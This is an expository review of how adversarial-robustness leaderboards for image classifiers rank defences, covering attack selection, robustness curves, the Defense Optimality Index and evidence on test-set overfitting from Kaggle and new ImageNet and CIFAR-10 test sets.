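This measure has the same weakness as the average, because related attacks count several times. If the organisers added ℓ1 to the example, with the same ratios as the other norms, A's share would rise from 7 of 15 subsets (47%) to 19 of 31 (61%), although no defence had changed. The share also depends on how defences are scored. B leads in 13% of the original subsets when the score is the average over attacks, but in 60% when it is the worst case. The measure would work better as a warning about fragile ranks than as another ranking.

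Organisers could instead publish how much the whole order changes. *fNIRSAtlas* (November 2026), a benchmark for classifying brain signals measured with near-infrared light, does this for its 22 tasks. For each subset size, it ranks the models on every subset, or on 1,000 random ones if there are more, and compares each result with the full ranking using Spearman's rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated, −1 for reversed). On the five tasks shared with an earlier benchmark, the correlation was 0.78, and only 3 of 45 pairs of models differed significantly. With nine attack types, a robustness leaderboard could check all 511 subsets without sampling.

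A separate user ranking and an automatic record seem clearly worthwhile, since both take little effort to provide and neither weakens the official ranking. Named subsets would do the most to limit cherry-picking in papers, but only if reviewers and readers insisted on them.

### CARBEN's sliders

*CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) gives users more detailed control over the attack. Its website combines an ℓ∞ perturbation with changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. Users set each with a slider and immediately see the altered image and the predictions of three models. Elsewhere on the site, they can reorder the changes, which affects the result.

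The sliders let users explore one picture at a time and do not affect the leaderboard. CARBEN ranks models by their accuracy under "full attacks", which combine all six changes and search automatically for the most damaging order. The ranking is therefore as fixed as MultiRobustBench's, but users are unlikely to mistake the result of a slider setting for a model's rank.

Hsiung and colleagues took the top ten models from RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table and compared their order under AutoAttack and under the combined attacks. The rank correlation was 0.38 for full attacks and 0.16 for "semantic attacks", which leave out the ℓ∞ change. They conclude that a ranking based only on norm-limited attacks is biased and incomplete.

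The correlations are weak evidence because they are based on only the top ten models. At that sample size, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to differ significantly from zero, and the true value behind the 0.38 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. Those models also had similar AutoAttack scores, so small differences could change their order. A comparison across the whole table would probably have shown closer agreement.

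The accuracies themselves are more convincing. These are the top three CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, in per cent:

| Model | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Semantic attacks | Full attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized adversarial training | 85.37 | 41.92 | 70.33 | 21.70 |
| Generated training data | 85.64 | 56.85 | 22.21 | 6.56 |
| Generated training data, 100 million images | 88.74 | 66.10 | 17.37 | 4.88 |

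Ranking the three by AutoAttack would reverse their order. The winner's lead is unsurprising, since it comes from the same research team as the leaderboard and its training included combined attacks of this kind.

Dai and colleagues object that CARBEN's changes to hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast are much weaker attacks than StAdv and ReColor, although easier to notice. They also object that CARBEN tests each change at only one strength, and they doubt that its scores reflect robustness to multiple attacks. Pin-Yu Chen, one of Dai's coauthors, had also worked on CARBEN.

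The table suggests that this is only partly right. Semantic attacks had a large effect on the third model, reducing its accuracy from 88.74% to 17.37%. But a model trained for them kept 70.33%, so they are fairly easy to withstand with preparation. The competitiveness ratio can reflect both facts. With the first model as the reference, the third would score 100 × 17.37/70.33, or about 25, which is a serious failure given how well a prepared model can do. This is a reason to include combined attacks of this kind in a worst-case ranking, even if each change is weak by itself.

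### Rankings that follow the user's weights

Unlike MultiRobustBench, *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) lets users change the ranking. The platform tests language models on accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness (mostly to typing errors and rephrasing). Users set a weight for each measure, and the site immediately re-ranks the models. The default ranking puts half the weight on accuracy and splits the rest equally among the other measures. Ma and colleagues argue that no single ranking can suit everyone. For example, a ranking by accuracy is little help to an engineer who needs a small, fast model for a household device.

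The measures have different units, so the combined "Dynascore" first converts each into points of accuracy:

Dynascore = sum over measures M of [weight of M × value of M / exchange rate of M]

The site calculates the exchange rate from the models on the leaderboard. It sorts them by accuracy, divides the difference in M by the difference in accuracy for each neighbouring pair, and averages the absolute values. If the rate for memory is 2 gigabytes per point, saving 2 gigabytes counts as much as gaining one point of accuracy.

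In one sentiment analysis example (judging whether a text is positive or negative), FastText, a small and fast model, was last of seven in the default ranking. When Ma and colleagues split the weight between accuracy, speed and memory, FastText rose to third, ahead of T5, which was 20 points more accurate but used over five times as much memory.

A model's score depends on which other models are present, because they affect the exchange rates. In the published sentiment figures, the rate works out to about 2.4 gigabytes per point of accuracy. Most of that comes from one pair, T5 and RoBERTa, whose accuracies differ by half a point while their memory use differs by almost 5 gigabytes. Without T5, the rate would be about 0.7, and each gigabyte saved would count for more than three times as much. A new entry can therefore change the scores of all the others, and possibly their order, even if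 the user's weights stay the same.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that scores change as models arrive, and they ask anyone who quotes a Dynascore to state at least the dataset, the weights and the time. These details are much the same as the record of selections proposed above. They also planned to put warnings on the site against quoting a Dynascore out of context. The platform itself runs every model on every dataset, so developers can't withhold poor results.

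Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, avoid the shifting exchange rates. They measured nine qualities of 326 image classifiers, including accuracy, three kinds of robustness and model size. Their QUBA score is a weighted average of how far a model lies from the typical model:

QUBA = [sum over i of wᵢ · (sᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ] / [sum over i of wᵢ]

Here sᵢ is the model's result for quality i, wᵢ is the weight, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation over the 326 models, excluding the top and bottom 10%. For qualities where lower is better, such as model size, the sign is reversed. The means and standard deviations stay fixed, so adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores. The choice of models used to calculate them also has little effect on the ranking. When Hesse and colleagues recalculated them five times, each time from 100 random models, the average rank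 correlation between the resulting rankings was 0.97.

They also doubled the weight of one quality, or group of related qualities, at a time. The top five stayed fairly stable when they emphasised accuracy, robustness, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) or resistance to misleading shortcuts. But when they emphasised class balance, meaning equal treatment of the classes, the Hiera family of models dominated.

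This stability would probably not hold if users chose the attacks. In QUBA's default settings, doubling a weight only raises a group such as robustness from one-sixth of the total to two-sevenths, whereas deselecting an attack removes it completely. Most of the nine qualities also tend to improve together, but a defence trained on norm attacks can fail badly against attacks that move pixels.

The default weights matter too, since many users will never change them. QUBA gives adversarial robustness one-eighteenth of the total weight, so a model can rank near the top with very little robustness. The overall winner, EVA02-B/14, kept only 21% of its normal accuracy under the two simple attacks that Hesse and colleagues used.

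## Plots for each attack and curves over attack strength

Users need to see the results behind a defence's score to choose attacks sensibly or to work out why the defence ranks where it does. MultiRobustBench draws four plots for each defence and lets users compare up to five defences. Dai and colleagues added the plots because users can't always tell from the overall score that a defence consistently fails against one type of attack.

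### MultiRobustBench's four plots

The first plot compares the defence's accuracy under each attack (vertical axis) with the accuracy of the reference model trained on that attack (horizontal axis). The two do equally well at points on the diagonal, and the defence does worse at points below it. The competitiveness ratio for an attack is 100 times the slope of the line from the origin to its point. The point with the flattest line determines the worst-case score.

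A point near the diagonal can also mean that the reference is poor. The references are small networks, and for attacks such as StAdv and ReColor, Dai and colleagues trained them with the same search method they later used for testing. If that method searches badly, both models will look more robust than they are, and the plot will not show this.

The second plot shows robust accuracy against ε, with one curve for each attack type. Each curve starts at the clean accuracy and falls as ε grows. A sudden drop just past the ε used in training suggests that the defence has been fitted to that budget. A weak attack makes the whole curve too high, but the curve can look as smooth as an accurate one.

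These curves can never rise, because Dai and colleagues computed them with a binary search that assumes a model which fails on an image at one strength also fails at every greater strength. Some attacks succeed less often with a larger budget. This is a clear sign that the attack's own search is faulty, since a larger budget permits everything a smaller one does, but the plot would not show it.

The third plot has two bars, which show the defence's score on the attacks used in its training and its score on all the others. A large gap means the defence is specialised. However, the two groups can differ greatly in size. If the plot counts attacks as the leaderboard's "attacks seen" column does, the first bar for a defence trained on ℓ2 changes up to 0.5 covers only five conditions, and the second covers 176. The second group includes 16 stronger ℓ2 attacks and 80 that limit a related norm in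 pixel or JPEG space. A defence with a ratio of 70 on these 96 attacks and 10 on the other 80 would have a second bar of about 43. This would suggest moderate robustness to unfamiliar attacks, even though the defence has very little robustness to those that differ most from its training.

The fourth plot has a bar for each attack type and is the quickest way to spot a weakness. Each bar is an average over 20 strengths, so a value of 50 could mean a ratio of 50 at every strength, or 100 at the ten lowest and zero at the ten highest. The robustness curves would distinguish these cases.

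A high bar can also come from a weak attack. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested a defence called random self-ensemble, which adds noise inside the network and averages the predictions. These are its accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, in per cent, next to those of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training:

| Attack | Random self-ensemble | Adversarial training |
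|---|---|---|
| NES (black-box) | 79.7 | 65.5 |
| SPSA (black-box) | 78.7 | 61.1 |
| NATTACK (black-box) | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| BIM (white-box, similar to PGD) | 23.5 | 48.3 |

The noisy defence would appear 14 points ahead on a bar for NES but 25 points behind on a bar for BIM. Dong and colleagues think the noise makes the gradient estimates from NES and SPSA useless. MultiRobustBench does not accept randomised models, but gradient masking could make its bars equally misleading.

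None of the four plots shows whether different attacks succeed on the same images. If a defence has 60% accuracy under StAdv and 60% under elastic attacks, the share of images it classifies correctly under both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

### What the breakdowns by attack revealed

Averaged over the 16 defences, the hardest attacks were the two that move pixels, elastic and StAdv. The best scores, 38.48 against elastic and 50.35 against StAdv, came from defences outside the overall top three. The best defence against elastic attacks was trained on ℓ∞ changes with extra synthetic images. The same method with ℓ2 changes came second overall but did worse against elastic attacks. The best defence against StAdv was perceptual adversarial training, which uses LPIPS changes. Neither of these two defences was trained on moved pixels, so there is probably a lot of room for improvement.

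Elastic attacks also caused the fall in worst-case scores during longer training on LPIPS perturbations. The breakdown by attack identified this problem but did not explain it. When Dai and colleagues trained on elastic attacks too, the curves hardly changed.

The breakdown also showed that the networks' worst-case score against LPIPS attacks, the kind used in their training, fell after about 100 passes through the data. Dai and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the training images.

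Extra synthetic images barely changed the overall worst-case score of networks trained on LPIPS changes, because Elastic attacks determined that score and the extra data did not help against them. The overall score therefore did not reflect the improvements for LPIPS, the three pixel norms and both JPEG attacks, or the significant drops for StAdv and ReColor.

Smaller networks did better overall, but larger ones tended to do better against StAdv and ReColor. Someone worried about colour changes would have drawn the wrong conclusion about network size from the overall score.

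### The case for whole curves

Researchers had argued for robustness curves well before MultiRobustBench. Dong and colleagues compared 16 defences under 15 attacks and strongly advised researchers to report results mainly as curves. Their main example compares Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training with TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against robustness. Under white-box attacks, TRADES was more accurate at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15.

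This example is weaker than it looks, because those values are about 13/255 and 38/255, well above the usual 8/255. At 8/255, TRADES led 56.8% to 48.3% under BIM. The curves cross only at perturbations much larger than those used on most leaderboards.

Better evidence came the following year. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) had proposed curves as a replacement for "point-wise" measures, meaning accuracy at a single ε. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, then compared four defences on CIFAR-10 within the usual range. Converted from error rates, their robust accuracies in per cent were:

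| ε (ℓ∞) | Adversarial training | Robust-loss training | Margin regularisation with adversarial training | Margin regularisation for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62 | 57 | 58 | 46 |
| 4/255 | 32 | 43 | 37 | 26 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 27 | 16 | 9 |

Adversarial training ranks first at ε = 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. The networks were small, with two convolutional layers, and the two lowest-ranked methods are only one point apart at 8/255. But the change in first place is large and occurs at values of ε that researchers commonly use.

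Risse and colleagues also proved that testing at a few more values of ε cannot fully solve the problem. For any two finite, non-overlapping lists of ε values, they can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every value on the first list and the other at every value on the second. The proof uses artificial data, so it does not show how often real curves cross. Reporting results for only one ε was common at the time, as in 12 of 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020.

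A curve can also reveal that a defence is overfit to the scored budget. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for models trained at ε = 0.1 on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, and found that both curves bend at about 0.1. They suggest that training may have pushed the decision boundary just beyond that distance from the images, which gives a good score at 0.1 but little benefit at larger budgets. A leaderboard that tested only at 0.1 would reward this overfitting.

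Dong and colleagues also plotted curves of accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries, which they treat as a measure of how much work an attacker needs. A defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps is more resistant than one whose accuracy falls to zero after ten, although the worst-case accuracy is zero for both. For a leaderboard, this curve may be more useful as a check on the attack. If accuracy is still falling at the last step, the reported accuracy is too high.

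### One smallest change per image

Running AutoAttack at dozens of values of ε would be expensive. A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in one run because it searches for the smallest change that makes the model fail on each image, instead of testing one fixed budget. If d(x) is the size of the smallest harmful change found for image x, then

robust accuracy at ε = share of images with d(x) > ε

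An image that the model already gets wrong has d(x) = 0. Once an attack has found a distance for every image, the model's accuracy under that attack at any ε is the fraction of images with d(x) > ε.

Scionis and colleagues built their 2026 benchmark on this method. They tested 20 defences on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, using 1,000 images per defence in each of four norms: ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0, which counts how many values change. They also adapted APGD, the PGD variant in AutoAttack, to search for minimum distances by shrinking its budget after each success and expanding it after each failure.

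Different attacks do best on different images, so the benchmark combines them into a curve called the attack frontier. For each image, the frontier uses the smallest adversarial perturbation found by any attack in the pool. It is the lowest estimate of robustness the pool can give, but still an upper bound on the true curve.

Running the whole pool on every new defence would take too much computation, so Scionis and colleagues selected smaller combinations limited to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the queries that bring the result closest to the frontier relative to the number of queries added. They chose the combinations using 17 of the defences and tested them on the other 13.

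At the usual ε, the 12,000-query combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 of these defences under ℓ2, and robust accuracy was 1.5 points lower on average than under AutoAttack. Under ℓ∞ it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five, and robust accuracy was 0.2 points higher on average. For RobustBench's main table, the new method therefore has the advantage of producing the full curve, but it is not a stronger test than AutoAttack at 8/255.

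The smaller combinations can still save time. Extra queries can only lower a defence's curve, so if a new defence is below an established one after 4,000 queries, more testing cannot reverse the result. Scionis and colleagues give an example in which this rules out a defence with a third of the full testing effort. A new defence that is ahead at that point still needs the full test.

### Telling a strong defence from a weak attack

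Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, addressed the problem of weak attacks by ranking attacks instead of defences. They collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks and ran them against up to nine models, with a limit of 2,000 queries per image. They then scored each attack by how close it came to the attack frontier:

optimality = (box − area under the attack's curve) / (box − area under the frontier)

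The box is the model's clean accuracy multiplied by the ε at which the frontier reaches zero. It equals the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds in that range. If the clean accuracy is 80% and the frontier reaches zero at 20/255, the box is 0.8 × 20 = 16, with ε in units of 1/255. If the area under the frontier is 6 and the area under the attack's curve is 7, the attack's optimality is (16 − 7)/(16 − 6), or 90%.

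This score helps diagnose a suspiciously robust model. Suppose an attack has an optimality of 98% on most models but 60% on a new defence. Other attacks must have found much smaller harmful changes on that defence, so the first attack's curve is too high. If the first attack's optimality is instead 98% on the new defence, no combination of attacks in the pool did much better, which is some evidence that the defence is strong.

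A simpler check is to extend the curve and see whether it reaches zero. With no limit on ε, an attacker can replace the picture entirely, so a working attack should always succeed. One implementation of the BB attack succeeded on only 42.9% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ∞ with no limit, which suggests a fault in the attack. But an attack can nearly pass this check and still be weak. One version of DeepFool succeeded on 98.3% of images but had an optimality of only 46.8%, because the changes it found were much larger than necessary.

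The same attack can vary widely in strength between implementations. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that APGD's optimality on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. The AttackBench paper attributes this gap to the number of random starts. The weaker version used five by default instead of one, so it ran out of queries before it could try smaller budgets. A leaderboard that shows curves should therefore state which code and settings produced them.

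Optimality compares attacks only with each other, which is a serious limitation. If a defence makes every attack in the pool less effective, the frontier is too high and all the attacks can appear close to optimal. AttackBench and Scionis and colleagues' benchmark both use only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that their results are not reliable for models that mask gradients. The loss-surface plots discussed earlier can help explain such cases, but finding them requires adaptive attacks.

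### The defence frontier and the Defense Optimality Index

Cinà and colleagues criticised Dong and colleagues' curves because readers have to compare defences by eye. A leaderboard has to rank its entries, so Scionis and colleagues reduce each curve to an area.

They first construct a defence frontier. For each image, they take the largest of the minimum distances found across all the defences. This gives the curve of an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is then

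DOI = area under the defence's curve / area under the defence frontier

Here is an invented example with two defences and four images. The entries are the smallest harmful changes, in units of 1/255.

| Image | Defence A | Defence B | Defence frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | 11 | 22 | 22 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 8 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Area under the curve | 7.5 | 11 | 11.75 |

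Defence A's accuracy is 75% up to ε = 9, 50% from 9 to 10, 25% from 10 to 11, and zero after that. The area under its curve is 0.75 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.5. The area under defence B's curve is 1 × 2 + 0.75 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 8 = 11. A's index is 7.5/11.75, or 64%, and B's is 94%. A ranks first at ε = 8, but B ranks first by the index.

Each image adds to the area until the attack is strong enough to fool the model, so the area equals the average of the distances. For A, the area is (0 + 9 + 10 + 11)/4 = 7.5. The DOI therefore ranks defences by the average size of the smallest harmful change.

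### How much do the rankings change?

Scionis and colleagues recalculated AutoAttack's ranking at ten values of ε. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 defences moved at least five places over the range. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten moved at least two places. They conclude that rankings at a single ε are unstable.

Another of their plots seems to contradict this. It shows pairs of defences that swap places beyond the usual ε, but only one pair is under ℓ∞, and they describe it as the only case they observed. One crossing between neighbours moves two defences by one place each, so it could not have moved all ten by two.

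The explanation seems to be that the rank changes cover the whole range of ε, while the plot of crossings covers only values above the usual one. If only one crossing occurred above that value, nearly all the reordering under ℓ∞ must have happened at smaller ε, where clean accuracy affects the order more. The paper's introduction obscures this by attributing the reordering to varying ε "beyond" the RobustBench value.

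The published scores also suggest that there may be more than one crossing. The ImageNet defence labelled I3 ranks first at the usual ε, with 54.1%, but fourth by the index. I4, one of the defences that overtake it, scores only 51.3% at the usual ε, so it must lead I3 at smaller or larger values of ε to have the larger area. If it leads at larger values, this is a second crossing of the kind the plot was meant to show.

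The choice of ε matters more under some norms than others. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, defence C8 moves from 14th at the usual ε to third by the index, and C9 moves from 15th to seventh. Some of these changes in rank reflect only small differences in score. The defences ranked fifth to 14th at the usual ε are within about eight points of each other, and each score, measured on 1,000 images, has a sampling error of about three points either way.

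The two rankings are nearly the same under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the setting of RobustBench's main table. No defence moves more than two places. C6 makes the biggest move, from third to first, and at the usual ε it was only 12 images out of 1,000 behind the leader. The instability that Scionis and colleagues report is real, but it has little effect on the order most readers consult.

The choice of norm makes a much bigger difference. These are the DOI ranks of five of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences:

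| Defence | Changes used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

C6 leads under ℓ∞ but is in the bottom half under every other norm. C9 was trained on three norms but still ranks 15th under ℓ∞. Results on ImageNet were more consistent, with three defences (I4, I9 and I10) in the top four under all four norms. A leaderboard with full curves for ℓ∞ alone would still not show most of the differences in the table.

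### Objections to ranking by area

One objection is that the DOI depends on which defences are in the pool. Suppose someone adds a defence C to the earlier example, with distances of 0, 0, 0 and 40. C gives no robustness on three of the four images, but it raises the frontier's area from 11.75 to 16.25. A's index drops from 64% to 46% and B's from 94% to 68%, although neither defence has changed.

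A and B stay in the same order, however, because the index divides every defence's area by the same number. The objection therefore applies to quoted values and to comparisons between norms, but adding a defence cannot reorder the existing ones within a norm. Scionis and colleagues have published a fixed pool so that new defences are measured against the same frontier.

Changes to the attacks are more of a concern because they alter the distances themselves. C9's index under ℓ0 increased from 60.8 to 64.6 when the attack's query limit rose from 4,000 to 12,000. More queries cannot make a defence more robust, so the frontier must have fallen faster than C9's own curve. The order was still the same at all three query limits in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, and it differed only slightly in the other two.

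A more serious objection is that the DOI's treatment of large ε can decide the ranking. The DOI needs no reference ε, but it counts every ε equally up to the largest change that any defence withstood on any image, which is also a choice. In the example, 45% of B's area comes from ε above 8. If the area were measured only up to ε = 8, A and B would tie with an area of 6. Image 4 alone supplies half of B's total, so a few very robust images can raise a defence's rank considerably.

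A large enough change alters what the picture shows, so the original label is no longer right. Risse and colleagues looked for the closest pair of images from different classes in each of several datasets. In CIFAR-10, that pair differed by 0.27 (about 69/255) in the ℓ∞ norm. Accuracy and robustness must conflict once the allowed change reaches half that distance, because an image midway between the two is within 0.135 (about 34/255) of both, and a classifier can give it only one label. Risse and colleagues instead treat the full distance as the point where the conflict starts.

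That is far above the usual budget for CIFAR-10, but the limit varies greatly between datasets. For German traffic signs, the closest pair differed by only 0.07, so the conflict starts at about 9/255. These limits come from the closest pair in each dataset and are a poor guide to typical images. A person might also stop recognising an object after a much smaller change, since an attacker can blur or grey out a picture without turning it into another one from the dataset.

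People notice changes well before that point. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. Participants correctly identified most altered images at ε = 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255, but almost always missed the smallest changes. Redgrave and Czajka argue that robustness at small ε therefore matters more, especially where a human operator might spot the attack.

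Their experiment measured whether people noticed a change, not whether they would have named the wrong bird. The participants had seen examples and knew what to look for, so people would probably notice less in ordinary use. And if no person looks at the images, an obvious change can do as much harm as an invisible one. The results therefore support giving small ε more weight only for some uses.

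Finally, very different curves can have the same area. One defence might withstand all changes up to 4/255 and nothing larger, while another withstands changes up to 8/255 on half the images and misclassifies the rest even without an attack. Both have an area of 4. The first would suit someone worried about changes too small to see, but the second would be unusable for most purposes because its clean accuracy is only 50%. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise users to compare defences over the part of the curve that matters for their application.

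## Kaggle, ImageNet and Chatbot Arena: repeated testing and selective reporting

Robustness curves for a finished model do not show how many other models its developers tested first. Repeated testing lets developers overfit to the test images or report only their best result. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from leaderboards that involve no attacks.

### How scores leak the hidden answers

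Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, gives contestants the test inputs but keeps the correct labels secret. After each submission, contestants see a public score that covers only part of the test set. The rest determines a private score, which Kaggle reveals at the end and uses to pick the winner.

Blum and Hardt describe a way to climb the public table without looking at the data at all. It works as follows in a contest with yes-or-no labels:

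1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score 50% or better and discard the rest.
3. For each test item, take the answer that most of the kept lists give.
4. Submit the resulting list.

Each kept list is, by luck, slightly better than chance on the scored labels, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. If 4,000 labels count towards the public score, a kept list gets about 50.6% of them right on average. A vote among the 500 or so lists kept from 1,000 submissions would get about 61% of them right, but still only half of the labels that do not count towards the score.

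Blum and Hardt simulated this attack with 12,000 labels, using 4,000 of them to compute the public score. Under Kaggle's usual method, which reports each score to five decimal places, the public score soon became badly inflated, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at about 50%.

With k submissions and n scored labels, the attack inflates the score by an amount that grows like √(k/n). If contestants fixed all their submissions in advance, the largest error would grow only like √(log k / n). For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 labels, these are 0.32 and 0.026, ignoring constant factors. Most of the risk therefore comes from using earlier scores to design later submissions.

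### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, withholds scores that are not clearly better than the contestant's previous best. The organisers choose a step size η and follow these steps for each submission:

1. Compute its error rate on the scored labels.
2. If this is lower than the best error rate displayed so far by more than η, display it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. It becomes the new best.
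3. Otherwise, display the old best again.

Suppose η is 0.01 and the displayed best is 0.20. If a submission has an error rate of 0.195, the leaderboard returns 0.20, and the contestant learns only that the submission was not much better. If the error rate is 0.187, it returns 0.19. The displayed figure can fall at most about 100 times before it reaches zero, so a contestant receives few informative answers, however many lists they submit. This defeats the random-guessing attack, which needs a separate score for every list.

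The Ladder does not try to estimate every submission accurately. Its "leaderboard error" is the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the displayed best error rate and the true error rate of the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt prove that, for a suitable η, this gap is very likely to be no larger than the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 labels, the expression equals about 0.12, again ignoring constants. A guarantee of 12 percentage points is far too loose to separate submissions with similar scores, but it barely loosens as submissions accumulate. A million submissions would raise it only to 13 points. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n).

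A suitable η is hard to choose in advance, so they also offer a version that sets the threshold automatically. It displays a new score only if the improvement exceeds s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, across test items, of the difference in error between the new submission and the previous best. This is a lenient significance test, at roughly the 15% level.

They replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality through this version, and the ranking hardly changed. They also used the private data to compare the top public entry with each of the next nine. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the eighth and ninth entries differed significantly from the first.

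The Ladder's guarantee assumes one account per contestant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts one person holds if the error is to stay below a given size.

RobustBench could not use the Ladder with its current test set, because the labels of CIFAR-10's test images are public. Developers can compute exact scores themselves as often as they like, and could in principle train on the test images.

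### What happened when researchers collected new test images

If years of repeated testing had fitted models to particular images, those models should do worse on new ones, and the most recent models should lose the most. Recht and colleagues tested this by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 (2,000 images) and ImageNet (10,000). They drew on the original image sources and followed the original selection and labelling procedures as closely as they could. These are some of their results:

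| Dataset | Model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
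| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Every model lost accuracy, but the better models lost less. On CIFAR-10, the results lie close to the line

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

so an improvement from 95% to 97% on the old images corresponds to one from about 88% to 91% on the new ones. The slope for ImageNet is 1.11. If the newer models had owed their gains to fitting the old images, both slopes should have been below 1.

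Recht and colleagues divide the drop into sampling error, an "adaptivity gap" from fitting the old test set, and a "distribution gap" from differences between the old and new images. The drop is too large to be explained by sampling error, and the slopes are evidence against an adaptivity gap. They attribute the drop mainly to the new images being slightly harder. When they built an ImageNet test set from only the easiest candidate images, the models recovered almost all of their original accuracy.

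Their experiment cannot rule out that repeated testing inflated every model's score by a similar amount, but that would not affect a ranking. It is also better evidence about the order of the whole table than about the order at the top. On ImageNet, the old leader fell to third and the model in fourth place rose to first, although the two have the same new accuracy after rounding.

Kaggle's private scores provide a cleaner test, because the public and private parts of a test set usually come from a random split of the same data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions. In 33 of the 34 contests that used plain accuracy, the public and private scores rose together almost one for one. The organisers of the other contest confirmed that their split was not properly random.

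The top tenth of submissions should show the most overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues examined the four largest accuracy contests and found a noticeable difference between public and private scores in two. The difference was only about one point in each, and in one of them the private scores were higher. Further statistical tests suggested slightly more overfitting among top submissions than among teams' first attempts. Larger gaps appeared mainly in contests with very small test sets, such as one with 90 public items, or with flawed splits.

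An average gap of less than a point can still matter for a leaderboard. Roelofs and colleagues compared scores instead of ranks because many contestants often have nearly equal scores, so noise can change their ranks a lot even without overfitting.

Results are similar for automated tuning, in which software searches for a model's best settings. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no harm from fitting the validation data in about 60% of the runs it examined.

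### Why similar models overfit less

The theory allows far more overfitting than researchers have found. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) argue that this is partly because the models people test are similar. They count two models as agreeing on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, the average agreement was 85%. It would have been 62% if models with the same accuracies had made their mistakes independently. Agreement was 97.5% among 20 CIFAR-10 models from an automated search, which had an average accuracy of 96.8%. Independent mistakes would have given about 94%.

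If two models make the same mistakes and a test set happens to contain few of the images they find hard, both scores will be too high by about the same amount. Testing the second model therefore adds little chance of a misleading result. Many ImageNet images do not separate the models. All 66 models classified the same 27.8% of the images correctly and the same 4.7% incorrectly.

Mania and colleagues used this to tighten the usual guarantee. For ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the standard calculation allows about 257,000 models, chosen in advance, before there is a 5% risk that any score is off by more than one point. Accounting for 85% agreement between models raises that number about fourfold.

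Contestants' habits may also limit overfitting. Blum and Hardt point out that people who only check whether a new model clearly beats their old one are in effect following the Ladder algorithm.

### Does this carry over to robust accuracy?

Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on RobustBench's models with three variants of CIFAR-10: Recht and colleagues' new test set, a set of images from a different source, and a set of artificially corrupted images. Robust accuracy on all three rose clearly with robust accuracy on the original test set, so apparently little of the models' robustness came from developers fitting them to the original images.

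This is weaker evidence than the ImageNet result. The models date from 2021 or earlier, so they do not include the current leaders. A correlation across weak and strong models is also little evidence for the order of the top five. With 2,000 images and a robust accuracy of 70%, the sampling error is about two points either way.

Croce and colleagues also used the same attack on the new images as on the old ones, so they did not test for overfitting to the attack.

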